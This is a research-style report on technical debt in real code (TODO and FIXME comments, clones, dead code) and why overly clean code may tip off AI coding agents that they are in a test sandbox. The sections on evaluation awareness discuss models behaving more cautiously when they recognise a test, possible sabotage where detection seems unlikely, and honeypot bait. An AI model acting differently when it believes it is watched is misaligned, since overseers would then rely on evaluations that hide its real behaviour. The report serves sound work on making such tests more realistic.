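# Technical debt and code smells as signs of realistic code in AI test sandboxes

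## What are technical debt and code smells, and why do they matter to a test sandbox?

Technical debt is a shortcut in software that saves work now but makes later changes harder. Software maintained for years usually contains a lot of it, such as TODO comments, unused functions, code copied between files, inconsistent naming styles, and workarounds for bugs in third-party libraries. Companies mostly care about technical debt because it slows their programmers down. It matters to researchers who test AI coding agents because they often run their tests in simulated software projects, which may be much cleaner than real ones. If an agent can tell from the clean code that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may not predict how it behaves in real work.

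### Debt, principal and interest

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in a 1992 conference report on WyCash, a large program for managing financial portfolios, according to his list of publications, *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he recalls that he needed to explain to his boss why the team kept reworking the program, and he chose the comparison to a loan because they made financial software. Releasing early is like borrowing because the team gets something sooner than it otherwise could. Until the team rewrites the program to fit what it has learned since, every further change takes longer, and that extra time is the interest.

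In *Technical Debt*, Martin Fowler (2019) gives the example of a confusing module structure that turns a four-day feature into a six-day one. The two extra days are the interest, and the five days it would take to clean up the structure are the principal. Cleaning up first would bring the total for one feature to nine days instead of six, but for three such features it would take seventeen days instead of eighteen. Fowler concedes that nobody can measure these amounts objectively. He also notes that a bank charges interest as time passes, whereas a messy module adds no work until somebody has to change it. Ugly code that nobody touches can therefore stay as it is, which is reason enough to expect old debt in healthy, working software.

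Cunningham used the term "technical debt" for the gap between what a team has come to understand about a problem and what its program still reflects, a narrower meaning than most people now give it. He says he was never in favour of writing code poorly. *Managing Technical Debt* (Allman, 2012) takes the broader view that has since become common, and counts any shortcut that falls short of good practice: a slow algorithm, an obscure error message, missing tests or documentation. The broader sense is more useful for building a sandbox, because the builder can see and count such shortcuts. Debt in Cunningham's sense is harder to fake, because code can be tidy line by line and still rest on an idea that the team gave up two years ago, with no comment to show where.

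Allman also remarks that very few systems have no TODO, FIXME or XXX comments in their source. His remark is based on an engineer's experience, not a count, but these comments are the easiest debt to count. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry*, Li, Soliman and colleagues (2022) use the term self-admitted technical debt (SATD) for shortcuts that developers acknowledge in writing, and they looked for it in issue trackers and commits as well as comments. The notion comes from Potdar and Shihab. According to *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt* (2020), they mined five software systems to see how much of this debt the systems contained, what led to it and how likely developers were to remove it. Developers don't always use TODO comments to admit debt, though. The same paper mentions work by Storey and colleagues in which developers used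 them to ask each other questions about the code.

### Code smells

A code smell is a visible feature of code, such as a very long function, that often points to a design or maintenance problem. Kent Beck coined the phrase, and he and Fowler popularized it in a chapter of Fowler's book *Refactoring*. (Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing what it does.) Bergmann (2026), in *Code smells, explained*, quotes Fowler's definition, "a surface indication that usually corresponds to a deeper problem in the system". *Code Smell*, a page on Cunningham's wiki, likewise stresses that a smell is a hint, not a certainty, and that a programmer who investigates one may decide to leave the code as it is.

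An early version of the chapter *Bad Smells in Code* lists duplicated code first. The second edition lists 24 smells, starting with "Mysterious Name". Beck and Fowler decline to give thresholds for any of them. In their experience, no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition, and readers have to develop their own sense of how many lines are too many.

A static analyser, a program that finds smells and likely errors by reading code without running it, needs a numerical threshold to identify a smell such as a long function. PMD, an open-source analyser for Java and several other languages, has built-in rules and lets users write their own, so someone has to decide whether a long function begins at 50 lines or at 200. That choice affects how many smells the analyser reports, so two studies may disagree about how smelly code is because they used different thresholds.

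### One function with five kinds of debt

The Python function below is invented. It adds up an order for an invoice, and it works.

```python
 1  def invoice_total(order, region):
 2      # TODO: read the VAT rates from the settings file
 3      rate = Decimal("0.25") if order.country == "DK" else Decimal("0.19")
 4
 5      goods = 0
 6      for item in order.items:
 7          price = item.unit_price * item.quantity
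 8          if item.discount:
 9              price = price - item.discount
10          goods = goods + price
11
12      services = 0
13      for item in order.services:
14          price = item.unit_price * item.quantity
15          if item.discount:
16              price = price - item.discount
17          services = services + price
18
19      netTotal = (goods + services) * (1 + rate)
20      # PDF library crashes on Decimal, remove this when version 3 is out
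21      return float(netTotal)
```

| Line | Label | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unused parameter | Every caller has to supply `region`, but nothing in the function reads it. Line 3 goes by the order's country. |
| 2 | TODO (self-admitted debt) | The author knew that tax rates do not belong in the code and left them there. |
| 12–17 | Copied block (a code clone) | These lines repeat lines 5–10 with different names. Anyone who changes how discounts work has to remember both places. |
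| 19 | Naming mismatch | `netTotal` holds the amount with tax, so it is not net. It also has a capital letter where the other names have underscores. |
| 20–21 | Workaround | The function converts an exact decimal into a less exact number because somebody else's library fails on decimals. |

The comment on line 20 is an example of "on-hold" debt, a type that Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019) identified in *Wait For It* from a study of 335 comments. The developer is waiting for an event or for a fix in other software, and writes down the condition. Version 3 may have come out long ago without anybody returning to this line.

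An analyser with suitable rules would catch the unused parameter, the repeated block, the TODO and the stray capital letter, but it would be much less likely to detect that the net total includes tax. A competent programmer could fix most of these problems in 15 minutes by moving the repeated block into its own small function (as Beck and Fowler recommend), renaming a variable and dropping the parameter. The code would then be shorter and better, but it would contain almost no trace of the people who had worked on it.

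### How a sandbox loses its debt

A sandbox is an isolated software environment where researchers test an AI agent. In this report, it is a simulated software project. The agent gets a task, reads and edits files, and runs commands, and the researchers later study a record of what it did. The isolation is meant to keep harmful actions from affecting anything outside the sandbox.

Technical debt can be missing from a sandbox because a language model writes the project from scratch. Petri, an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic, uses one model (the auditor) to stage a scenario for another (the target). *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor generates the responses to the target's tool calls. When the target opens a file, the file may not exist, and the auditor makes up its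 contents. No team has worked on that code or run out of time on it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that without enough guidance the auditor also gave the target suspiciously convenient tools, and tool responses that seemed obviously fake.

Real code can also lose its technical debt if someone tidies it before use. A builder who turns a repository into a test wants it small, quick to start and free of hints about the answer, and so has a reason to delete unused modules, strip comments and run an automatic formatter over the rest. This is inferred from incentives, and documented practice can be milder. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes environments for training, rather than testing, coding agents, made from pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in 18 programming languages.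 The developers kept a pull request only if they could recover a complete task from it, the project built in a container, and the test script failed before the change and passed after it. None of these steps cleans the code, but they may still favour well-kept projects, since a neglected one is less likely to build.

One way to avoid much of the problem is to start from real work. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes real coding-agent sessions and has an auditor continue them. Across three recent coding models, the continuations largely kept the realism of the original sessions. Any technical debt the agent had already encountered in a session would carry over into the continuation.

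### Why a recognisable test is worth less

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that researchers are testing it, whether or not it mentions this. Souly and colleagues measure it in two ways. They count how often a model raises the possibility of a test unprompted, in its reasoning or its answers, and they prompt models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the unprompted remarks as a lower bound, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. They treat the prompted comparison as closer to an upper bound, because a model that can identify a test when prompted may not have considered the possibility during the task.

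Recognition does damage when it changes behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the main worry, that a model acts more cautiously in a test than it would in real use and so looks safer than it is. A little algebra shows how bad this can get. Say a model misbehaves at rate *p* when it takes the work for real and at rate *q* when it recognises a test, and it recognises the test in a share *r* of the runs. The researchers then measure

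(1 − *r*)·*p* + *r*·*q*

when what they want to know is *p*. Take an invented model that misbehaves in 4% of real jobs and never in a test it has seen through. If it sees through half the runs, the measured rate is 2%. If it sees through all of them the rate is zero, and the model looks exactly like a harmless one. If *q* equals *p*, on the other hand, recognition costs nothing. The trouble is that the researchers observe only the total, so they can't check which case they are in. Souly and colleagues admit as much about their own null result on sabotage: a model might sabotage safety research only where it is highly confident that nobody would catch it.

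### Cues from the task and cues from the surroundings

Souly and colleagues divide the signs that a model can use to recognise a test into task-driven and environment-driven cues. Task-driven cues come from the job itself. Anthropic's examples are unusual authority, access to sensitive information and contradictory goals. Environment-driven cues come from the files, the tools and the user. Anthropic's examples are implausible user behaviour, inconsistent tool responses and obviously planted honeypots (deliberate temptations to misbehave).

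The distinction matters in practice because researchers can't simply remove the task-driven cues. A test of whether a model abuses unusual authority has to give it unusual authority. Souly and colleagues add that such cues may be less harmful than they look, because if the same odd tasks turn up in deployment, the model will be just as suspicious there, and the test will still represent deployment reasonably well. This reasoning doesn't apply to environment-driven cues, which exist only in the test and which a builder can in principle remove.

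To separate the effect of the task from that of its surroundings, Souly and colleagues took records of their own institute's everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a model summarise the tasks, and reran them in the simulation. Because the tasks match, a model that can still distinguish the real transcripts from the simulated ones is mostly relying on the surroundings.

Missing technical debt counts as part of the surroundings, because the code reaches the agent through tool responses and is equally clean whether the job is to fix a date format or to switch off a safety monitor. This is inferred from the distinction, since Anthropic's list does not include tidy code. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a job to clear out dead code, where the debt is part of the task. A comment such as "TODO: remove the admin password from this file" is technical debt that also acts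 as bait for the agent.

### The hypothesis and its parts

The hypothesis is that the absence of technical debt is an environment-driven cue, and that restoring the debt makes a test more informative. This rests on four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Real code carries debt. This is the least controversial claim, but a builder needs more than a yes. The useful facts are how much debt there is, of which kinds, and how long it stays.
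2. Sandbox code carries less debt, or different debt. Both halves need checking. A model that writes a project from scratch might leave out the TODO comments and still repeat itself constantly, in which case the code is not too clean at all, just wrong in another way.
3. Tested models notice. Models do pick out simulated transcripts, in some comparisons nearly every time, but a transcript differs from real work in dozens of ways at once. To pin the effect on debt, somebody would have to change the debt and hold everything else still.
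4. Adding debt makes the test more informative. This does not follow even if models notice clean code. Debt also makes a project longer and harder to read, so an agent may behave differently simply because it has more to wade through. Anthropic ran into something like this when it made Petri's scenarios more realistic. Several models showed less unprompted initiative, and on reading the transcripts Anthropic found a likely reason: the honeypots now came later, with mundane content around them, and some models had missed them.

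## How common are TODO, FIXME and HACK comments, and how long do they last?

Debt that developers admit in comments is easy to count, so researchers know more about it than about any other kind. The counts go back to 2014 and differ widely, partly because they use different denominators. Some report the share of files that contain at least one such comment, others the share of comments that admit debt. A sandbox builder would also want the density, the number of debt comments per thousand lines of code. None of these figures can be calculated from the others. A file with forty TODOs counts once in the share of files, and a project whose developers rarely write comments can have a high share of debt comments but very few per thousand lines.

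### Shares of files and shares of comments

Potdar and Shihab (2014) made the first count. According to *A Survey of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Sierra, Shihab and Kamei, 2019), they extracted 101,762 comments from four large open-source systems, read them by hand and listed 62 words and phrases that signal debt, from "fixme" to "hope everything will work". They found debt in 2.4% to 31.0% of each system's files, according to *Automatic Identification of Self-Admitted Technical Debt from Four Different Sources* (Li, Soliman and Avgeriou, 2022). (At least one later paper gives the number of systems as five, but both of these summaries give four.) Sierra and colleagues quote only the upper figure. The lower one matters just as much for a sandbox, because it means that at least one large, real system had comments admitting debt in only about one file in forty.

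Maldonado and Shihab later read more than 33,000 comments from five more projects for *Detecting and quantifying different types of self-admitted technical Debt* (2015), but they were studying the kinds of debt rather than its frequency, and they had already removed comments that seemed unlikely to contain any. Bavota and Russo (2016) repeated Potdar and Shihab's work on 159 projects. They reused the same list of phrases and, according to *MAT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2019), found that it rarely raised false alarms. But a short list misses many comments that admit debt, so counts made this way are probably too low.

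PENTACET, a much larger data set, holds 23 million comments from over 9,000 open-source Java projects. Its makers labelled more than 250,000 of them (about 1.1%) as debt, using machine learning as well as tags such as TODO. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Sridharan, Robredo and colleagues, 2025) uses this data to compare, for each project, the share of header comments that admit debt with the share of all other comments that do. Header comments stand above a class or function and describe it, while the others mostly sit inside the code.

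| Lines of code | Projects | Header comments, mean (median) | Inline comments, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 4,752 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 7.0% (3.1%) |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 527 | 0.9% (0.3%) | 3.8% (2.2%) |
| Over 1 million | 41 | 0.5% (0.3%) | 1.9% (1.0%) |

(The paper's text at one point describes the 7% as a share of debt comments. The formula and the table show that it is a share of inline comments.)

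The means are far above the medians, so a minority of projects with a great many debt comments must be raising them. A typical small project has about 3 debt comments per 100 inline comments, compared with a mean of about 7. The pooled figure is only 1.1%, probably because large projects supply much of the 23 million comments and have a low share of debt comments. Most sandboxes are small, so the first row is the natural comparison, though half of the real projects in that row fall below 3.1%.

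Sridharan and colleagues group projects by lines of code but report debt comments as a share of all comments, so their table doesn't show how many there are per line of code. This density matters because projects of very different sizes can have similar counts. For example, Wilson (2023) reports in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt* that FIXME appears 18 times in a small open-source project he contributes to, and almost exactly as often in the much larger code base he works on in his job. A sandbox builder can estimate a rough density by counting the comments in comparable projects and multiplying by the share that are debt comments. If those projects had 100 inline comments per thousand lines (an invented number), the median share for small projects would give about three debt comments per thousand lines, and the mean about seven.

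Almost all of this evidence comes from Java code. Pham, Sridharan and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, criticize the whole field for relying on Java, and they built a C++ data set of over 531,000 comments to begin to correct this. Anyone who applies the Java percentages to a Python or TypeScript sandbox is assuming that developers in those languages admit technical debt in comments at the same rate.

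### The figure of 1.86%

*TODO* (Al Mujahid and Imran, 2026), a study of comments about AI-generated code, cites earlier research that put the share of comments in which developers admit technical debt at 1.86%. It gives neither the number of such comments nor the total. The cited source is apparently a 2017 paper by Maldonado and colleagues, who trained a program to detect these comments.

It matters whether the 1.86% is a share of all comments or only of those left after filtering. Maldonado and Shihab's filters removed 77% of comments on average before anyone read the rest, and Maldonado and colleagues also filtered their data in 2017. At a 77% removal rate, 1.86% of all comments would be about 8% of the filtered comments, while 1.86% of the filtered comments would be only about 0.4% of all comments. The figure is close enough to PENTACET's 1.1% to be believable as a share of all comments,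 but its second decimal is not a sensible target.

Al Mujahid and Imran find it reassuring that 1.47% of the comments they studied met their criteria. But they studied a different population, in which every comment mentions an AI tool, and 15 of the 96 comments counted as meeting the criteria later turned out to be false positives.

### How the search method changes the count

The simplest way to count debt comments is to search for tags. Guo and colleagues chose four tags from those that seven popular programming editors recognise (TODO, FIXME, XXX and HACK) and counted a comment as debt if it contained any of them. Their method, MAT, needs no training data, and they propose it as a baseline that more sophisticated methods should beat. On ten Java projects whose comments Maldonado and colleagues had labelled by hand, it did surprisingly well against the best trained detectors of the time.

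A list of phrases like Potdar and Shihab's can also find admissions without a tag, such as "probably a bug". Guo and colleagues cite a test by Huang and colleagues on eight projects, in which an average of 77% of the comments the list flagged were really debt (a precision of 0.770). Its recall (the share of all debt comments that it found) was very low, partly because developers on different projects complain about their code in different ways.

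Trained classifiers learn which words indicate debt instead of taking them from a list. Maldonado and colleagues (2017) labelled 62,566 comments from ten projects, then trained a program on nine projects at a time and tested it on the tenth. The program gives each word a weight for or against debt. Huang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each project, kept only the most informative tenth of the words (366 out of 3,660 in ArgoUML, a diagram editor), and let the classifiers vote on each new comment. Ren and colleagues later used a neural network that can also show which phrases it relied on. *Binary and multi-class classification of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Arcelli Fontana, Di Rocco and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison of classifiers to large language models.

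Guo and colleagues argue that a search for four words keeps up with the trained detectors because the detectors rely heavily on the same tags. The test data may also favour the search. Maldonado and Shihab's filters discarded licence texts, commented-out code and documentation comments, but kept any comment that contained "todo", "fixme" or "xxx". If the later data went through the same filters, tagged comments were kept where similar untagged ones were dropped, which would inflate the results of a method that looks for tags. This is an inference from how the filters work, and Guo and colleagues did not test it.

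Searching for tags also finds comments generated by tools, which aren't admissions of debt. In *A First Look at Duplicate and Near-duplicate Self-admitted Technical Debt Comments*, Yasmin, Sheikhaei and Tian (2022) searched the history of five Apache Software Foundation projects for TODO, FIXME and XXX. They excluded 2,314 of the 7,861 hits (29%) because a tool had inserted the text, typically a phrase such as "auto-generated method stub". In Helix, one of the five projects, tools had inserted 1,056 of the 1,748 hits, so a tag search would report about two and a half times as much admitted debt as the developers wrote. The stubs still matter for realism, because an agent sees them when it opens a real Java project.

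Trained detectors also miss some self-admitted debt. Melin (2026), in *Multi-Artifact Analysis of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software*, ran one over 900,358 comments, commit messages, pull requests and issues from 23 scientific projects. Models trained on ordinary debt often missed the admissions specific to scientific software, and Melin had to train for those separately. A detector that Li and colleagues built for several sources at once is not fully reliable either. Its average F1 score was 0.611 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

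So two careful people can count these comments in the same project and get quite different totals. A builder comparing a sandbox with real code should run the same search on both, so that many of the method's errors affect both counts.

### Five types of admitted debt

Maldonado and Shihab sorted the comments into five types, which most later work uses. The percentages below come from Maldonado's data as Al Mujahid and Imran quote it. Al Mujahid and Imran give no separate figures for defect and documentation debt, which together make up the remaining 11.83% if the percentages are all of the same total.

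| Type | What the developer admits | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Misplaced logic, overlong functions, temporary workarounds | 71.84% | "TODO: - This method is too complex, lets break it up" |
| Requirement | A function or class is incomplete | 14.24% | "implement this" |
| Test | Tests are missing or need work | 2.09% | "add more tests" |
| Defect | The code has a known bug | Part of 11.83% | "TODO: Does not work. It's just generated from ChatGPT" |
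| Documentation | Documentation is missing or inadequate | Part of 11.83% | "This comment is generated by ChatGPT, which may not be accurate" |

Sierra and colleagues quote the design example, which is from ArgoUML. Yasmin and colleagues quote "implement this" and "add more tests" from their Apache projects. Neither group assigns these comments to a type, so the sorting here follows the definitions. The last two examples are from Al Mujahid and Imran, who assigned types but collected only comments that mention AI tools.

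Design debt is the most common type in every project, but Maldonado and Shihab found that its share ranged from 42% to 84%. Sierra and colleagues say that design and requirement debt together make up more than 90% of debt comments, while the figures in the table add up to 86%, possibly because one version of the data set has five projects and the other has ten. The difference is too small to matter to someone building a sandbox. A sandbox in which every TODO is a request for more tests would look odd, because only about one in fifty debt comments in this data is a request for tests.

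### Where the comments sit and how often they repeat

Inline comments are roughly three to four times as likely as header comments to contain an admission of technical debt, as the first table shows, and the difference holds for projects of every size. Developers mostly write these admissions next to the lines that bother them. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) gives an example that refers to specific code: "TODO - Move the next two subroutines to a new module called glad_setup?"

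Sridharan and colleagues also looked at the statements directly before and after each inline comment. In small projects, debt was most concentrated after exception handling, the code that deals with errors, followed closely by conditionals and definitions (of a function or a class, for example). Definitions ranked first in medium-sized projects and loops in the largest, though there were only 41 projects in that last group. Among the statements that came after a comment, definitions ranked first in all three groups. The percentages behind these rankings add up to 100 in each column, so the 21.57% for exceptions in small projects shows how exceptions compare with the other contexts, not the share of comments after exception handling that admit debt.

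A separate calculation in the same paper covers only the debt comments and groups them by the pair of statements around them. The most common position, between a branching statement such as `return` and a definition, accounted for about 9% to 11% of inline debt comments, depending on project size. The next most common positions were between two declarations or two ordinary expressions. No single position dominates, so a sandbox that put every TODO on the first line of a function would not look much like these projects.

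Sridharan and colleagues conclude that developers write these comments because they notice a problem while changing code, not out of neglect. Their data can't really settle that, because they recorded where each comment sits, and a comment in a sensible place may still have been ignored for six years.

Real debt comments also repeat one another. Yasmin and colleagues grouped the comments in their five Apache projects by similarity of meaning. Of the 7,861 hits, 3,520 had at least one duplicate or near-duplicate. That is 45% of all hits, or two thirds of the 5,286 left after removing auto-generated and one-word comments. The paper reports rates of 41.3% to 65% per project, but its percentages for Jackrabbit and Helix don't match the counts in its table, which give 42% and 25%.

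The researchers then read a sample of 500 groups and found that in 484 of them all the comments had the same cause. Most of the duplication came from developers copying code along with its comments. In 48.5% of the 484 groups, the comments sat in code clones of at least five lines, and in another 42% they sat in copied fragments of one to four lines, too short for most clone detectors. However, the figures cover a project's whole history. In Helix, developers often removed a file and created another in a different place, which makes one comment look like two. An agent that opened Helix on any given date would have found fewer duplicates than these figures suggest.

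### Good TODOs and poor ones

In *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) rated 46.7% of 2,863 TODOs from popular Java projects on GitHub as low quality. A poor TODO is ambiguous, incomplete or useless. A good one tells the next developer what has to be done, in enough detail to start without asking the author. The researchers used separate criteria for TODOs that set a task and TODOs that only give notice of something, because a notice can be clear without asking for any action.

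Poor TODO comments are vague, such as "Implement this" and "add more tests". Yasmin and colleagues found that such comments also cause another problem, which is that two developers could write identical words about unrelated problems. Most of the comments in the 16 groups whose causes differed were about this vague. A better example, from the code-hosting platform GitLab, is "TODO: remove eventHub hack after code splitting refactor", which names the thing to remove and the event that makes removal possible.

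Wang and colleagues chose popular projects because they expected more care there, so the share of poor TODOs elsewhere may well be higher than 46.7%. If every TODO in a generated project is a complete sentence with a reason and a next step, those TODOs are more helpful than about half of real ones. These studies did not involve any models under test, so they don't show whether a model would notice the difference.

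A real project may also have no TODOs. Wang and colleagues started with the 100 most popular Java repositories and kept 53, dropping some because they were tutorials and others because no TODOs were left after filtering. Some open-source projects forbid developers to submit code with TODOs, and some developers do not like to show them in public. The absence of TODOs is therefore weak evidence that a project is artificial.

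### Who adds them, who removes them, and when

According to Li and colleagues, Potdar and Shihab found that experienced developers tend to introduce more admitted debt than others. This fits the idea that admitting debt takes some judgement, since a beginner may take the same shortcut without recognising it as one. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* summarises a similar finding by Vidoni and co-authors, that programmers of mathematical software were usually deliberate and prudent about the debt they took on, even when they didn't know the term "technical debt".

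The person who writes the comment may not be the person who wrote the code. *Who (Self) Admits Technical Debt?* (2020) questions the term "self-admitted" for this reason and examines the issue in five Java projects. Wang and colleagues report that Fucci and colleagues, also using five Java projects, found that developers mainly introduce such comments through code changes and code reviews. In a review, one developer reads another's work before the project accepts it, and they may agree on a TODO as a compromise. Maldonado and colleagues found that the original authors often remove a considerable amount of the debt themselves.

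In the histories that Wang and colleagues followed, the TODOs that developers removed had lasted an average of 166.31 days, or about five and a half months. This average leaves out TODOs that nobody has removed, because they have no removal date. Suppose a project has ten TODOs, of which developers remove five after 100 days and leave the other five in place for three years and counting. The average time to removal is 100 days, even though half of the comments are more than ten times as old. Wang and colleagues quote Storey and colleagues, who found that many TODOs "remain hidden in the code for years". A snapshot of a real repository will therefore contain some TODOs much older than 166 days.

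Leaving these comments unresolved is often reasonable. Kamei and colleagues studied the debt comments in JMeter, a load-testing tool, and found that only 42% to 44% of the debt had positive interest, meaning it would take more effort to fix later than at the start. By that measure, waiting did not make the rest harder to fix.

Removing a comment doesn't always mean fixing the problem it describes. Earlier researchers had counted every removed comment as debt repaid, but Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, checked what had happened to the code. According to Sridharan and colleagues, the study found that 20% to 50% of the comments were removed by accident, for example when a developer deleted the whole class or method that contained them. Li and colleagues report from the same study that only about 8% of removals were mentioned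 in a commit message (the note that a developer attaches to a saved change). The other 50% to 80% of removals may have been deliberate repairs, but the project's history seldom confirms which ones were. Some of the repairs the study identified took extensive restructuring, but many needed only a local change to a method call or a condition.

Developers often add duplicate comments at different times and sometimes remove only one of them. Yasmin and colleagues tracked when comments were added and removed in 2,505 pairs of duplicates that had the same cause. Developers had added both comments in the same commit in only 848 pairs. In 526 pairs, or 21%, one comment had been removed and the other was still in the code. The remaining comment can be a TODO for a problem already solved elsewhere, or it can mark the one place where developers forgot to apply the fix.

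### Company code and open source

Nearly every number so far comes from open-source projects, because anyone can download them, but many sandboxes imitate companies' private code. The main comparison is a 2021 survey in which Zampetti and colleagues asked 101 developers from industry and open source how they record debt. Both groups use comments, commit messages, pull requests and issue trackers, with comments the most popular. Wilson, who reviewed the study, writes that it found more similarities than differences. However, developers in industry were more reluctant to acknowledge debt.

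In an older survey of developers of financial systems, 88% said they mark technical debt with such comments, according to *Understanding Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (2025). These developers don't sound reluctant, but the two results are compatible, since a developer can leave such comments and still leave fewer than a volunteer would. Both results are also self-reported. The embarrassment about TODOs on a public site that Wang and colleagues describe would have the opposite effect, making developers more candid in private code than in public code.

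Settling this would require running the same detector over a good sample of private and public code. Until then, the open-source shares are the best available starting point for a simulated company project, though there is some reason to think that employees admit a little less debt in their comments. Even if they do, their code may contain just as much debt.

### Debt recorded only outside the code

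Developers also admit debt in the issue tracker, where a project lists its bugs and tasks. In *Beyond the Code*, Xavier, Ferreira and colleagues (2020) measured how much of this debt is also admitted in code comments. They collected 286 closed issues that developers had labelled as technical debt, most of them from GitLab and from VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. For 167 of these, they found the pull request that resolved the issue. They reasoned that a developer who fixed the debt would also have deleted any comment admitting it, so they searched the deleted lines with a detector trained to recognise such comments.

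The detector found a debt comment for 48 of the 167 issues (28.7%). These were 26 of the 78 issues in VS Code (a third) and 22 of the 89 in GitLab (24.7%, though the paper prints 21.7%). Someone who searched only the comments would apparently not have learned that developers knew about the debt in the other 71% of issues.

The overlap may be even smaller, because some of the comments that Xavier and colleagues quote as hits are ordinary instructions, such as one telling GitLab users to move their projects before an update. Others are clear admissions of debt, such as a HACK in VS Code that is needed until an outside fix arrives. The detector could also have missed real admissions, which would make the overlap larger, and the sample leaves out debt that nobody fixed. The 71% is best read as "most", for two projects whose developers are unusually conscientious about labelling.

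Like the comments, the issues were mostly about design (169 of the 286, or 59%). They took longer to close than other issues, with a median of 16.7 days against 4.0, and attracted more discussion, although the fixes were no larger. The median fix changed 18 lines.

Li and colleagues ran their detector over 23.6 million comments, 1.3 million commit messages, 3.7 million sections of issues and 1.7 million sections of pull requests from 103 Apache projects, and concluded that admitted debt is spread evenly among the four sources. The detector's F1 score of 0.611 is too low to support fine comparisons, but its errors would have to be very uneven across the sources for comments to be the only one that matters. Developers also word their admissions differently depending on where they write. Issues and pull requests share the most keywords, and comments have the least in common with the rest, so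 TODO is largely a convention of code comments.

In a survey by Cassee and Di Penta, half of the respondents said that developers should discuss such debt in the issue tracker and not in the source code. Consistent labelling is rare, though. In *Technical Debt Management in OSS Projects*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) searched all of GitHub for issues with a debt label from 2009 to 2020 and found 35,278 of them in 3,598 repositories. Of those repositories, 31.1% had exactly one such issue, and in 69.0% a single developer had identified all of them. Only 8.2% kept up the labelling. Debt is harder to find without a label, but Bellomo and colleagues read 1,264 issues from four trackers and found 109 that described technical debt, including some with no tag to mark them as such.

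## How much dead and duplicated code do real projects carry?

Developers leave plenty of technical debt in a project without acknowledging it anywhere. Much of it is dead code, which never runs or produces a result that nothing uses, or code clones, which are fragments that repeat another fragment exactly or with changes. An agent that reads the files will come across both, even if no comment mentions them. Both are common in real projects, but measured shares range from under 1% to over 90%, largely because researchers count them in very different ways.

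### Four kinds of dead code

Unreachable code is code that can never run, such as a line after a `return`. An unused function could run, but nothing calls it. A stale feature flag is a switch that developers added to turn a feature on or off and never removed, so the program always takes the same branch and the other one is dead. Commented-out code is code that a developer turned into a comment, usually in case somebody wants it back.

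Code behind stale feature flags is the least clear-cut case of dead code. Uber's *Introducing Piranha*, which presents a tool for deleting stale flags, warns that this code might still run unexpectedly, for example after an error in the system that manages the flags. Developers also have to keep testing it.

Each kind of dead code needs a different search. A compiler or static analyser finds unreachable lines by tracing the possible paths through a function. To find unused functions, it has to work out which functions call which across the whole program. Reading the code often isn't enough to determine whether a flag is stale, because its current value may be stored in a separate system. Neither a compiler nor a run-time log can detect commented-out code, so a tool has to guess from whether a comment looks like code.

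### Why static analysis and run-time logs disagree

A static detector starts from a program's entry points, such as its main function, and follows every call it can find in the code. It counts the functions it reaches as alive and the rest as dead. With run-time logging, developers record which functions run while the program is in use for a while, and treat those that never ran as probably dead.

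Static analysis can miss dead code when the source code contains a call to it that can never happen. *A Multi-Study Investigation Into Dead Code*, by Romano, Vendome and colleagues, gives an example from LaTeXDraw, a drawing editor. When a user resizes a group of shapes, the program calls the method `rescaleX` on every shape in the group. The class for dots has a `rescaleX` too, but LaTeXDraw never puts a dot in a group, so that method never runs. A developer who searches for the name will find several calls that seem to use it. The method also has a bug that moves the dot instead of resizing it, but no user can ever encounter this bug.

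The opposite mistake is to report live code as dead. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) explains that in Python, JavaScript and Hack (Meta's own language) a program can call a function through a string. A detector that follows only ordinary calls will miss that call and may report the function as dead.

Run-time logs show such calls only if they happen during the recording. A function that prepares the yearly accounts will look dead in logs recorded from February to November. Romano and colleagues had to deal with this when they prepared versions of three programs without dead code. They ran each program on Windows, Linux and Macintosh, because some methods might run on only one of these, and then checked by hand every method that hadn't run. The developers they interviewed knew that logs of test runs can also hide dead code, because a test may call a function that the product no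 longer uses.

Meta combines the two methods in a system called SCARF. It builds a graph of which parts of the code refer to which others, then adds information from logs, such as which web addresses receive requests. If nobody visits `/photos/`, SCARF can delete the entry for that address and the code behind it, even though the codebase still contains a reference to that code. As a last check, it searches other files for the name as plain text. This check leaves some dead code in place, but Meta considers it worse to delete something that is still in use.

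Early versions of Meta's SCARF tool checked each item separately for references, so they missed groups of dead functions called only by each other. When Meta switched to analysing the whole dependency graph, it removed nearly 50% more dead code from one of its largest code bases. So even one company can get very different totals for the same code, depending on how it looks for dead code.

### Measured shares of dead code

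Romano and colleagues started with 2,484 Java desktop programs on GitHub, managed to build 35 of them, and ran a static detector on those. On average 15.9% of a program's methods were dead, and the median was 12.0%. Three programs had no dead methods, and one had 405. The researchers left out libraries because their functions are meant to be called by other programs and would look dead.

They also cite several company systems, which appear in the table. The Google figure comes from BestHub's *Large‑Scale Code Deletion at Google (Sensenmann Project)*, a second-hand account of a Google project to delete unused code automatically.

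| Code | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 35 open-source Java programs (Romano and colleagues) | Static analysis | Median 12% of methods, mean 16% |
| Java desktop programs in an earlier study by Romano's group | Static analysis | 5% to 10% of methods |
| A company's .NET web system (Eder and colleagues) | Run-time log | 25% of methods |
| Part of a company's PHP web system (Boomsma and colleagues) | Run-time log | About 30% of files |
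| Google's C++ code (BestHub) | Build graph and logs | Nearly 5% of the code |

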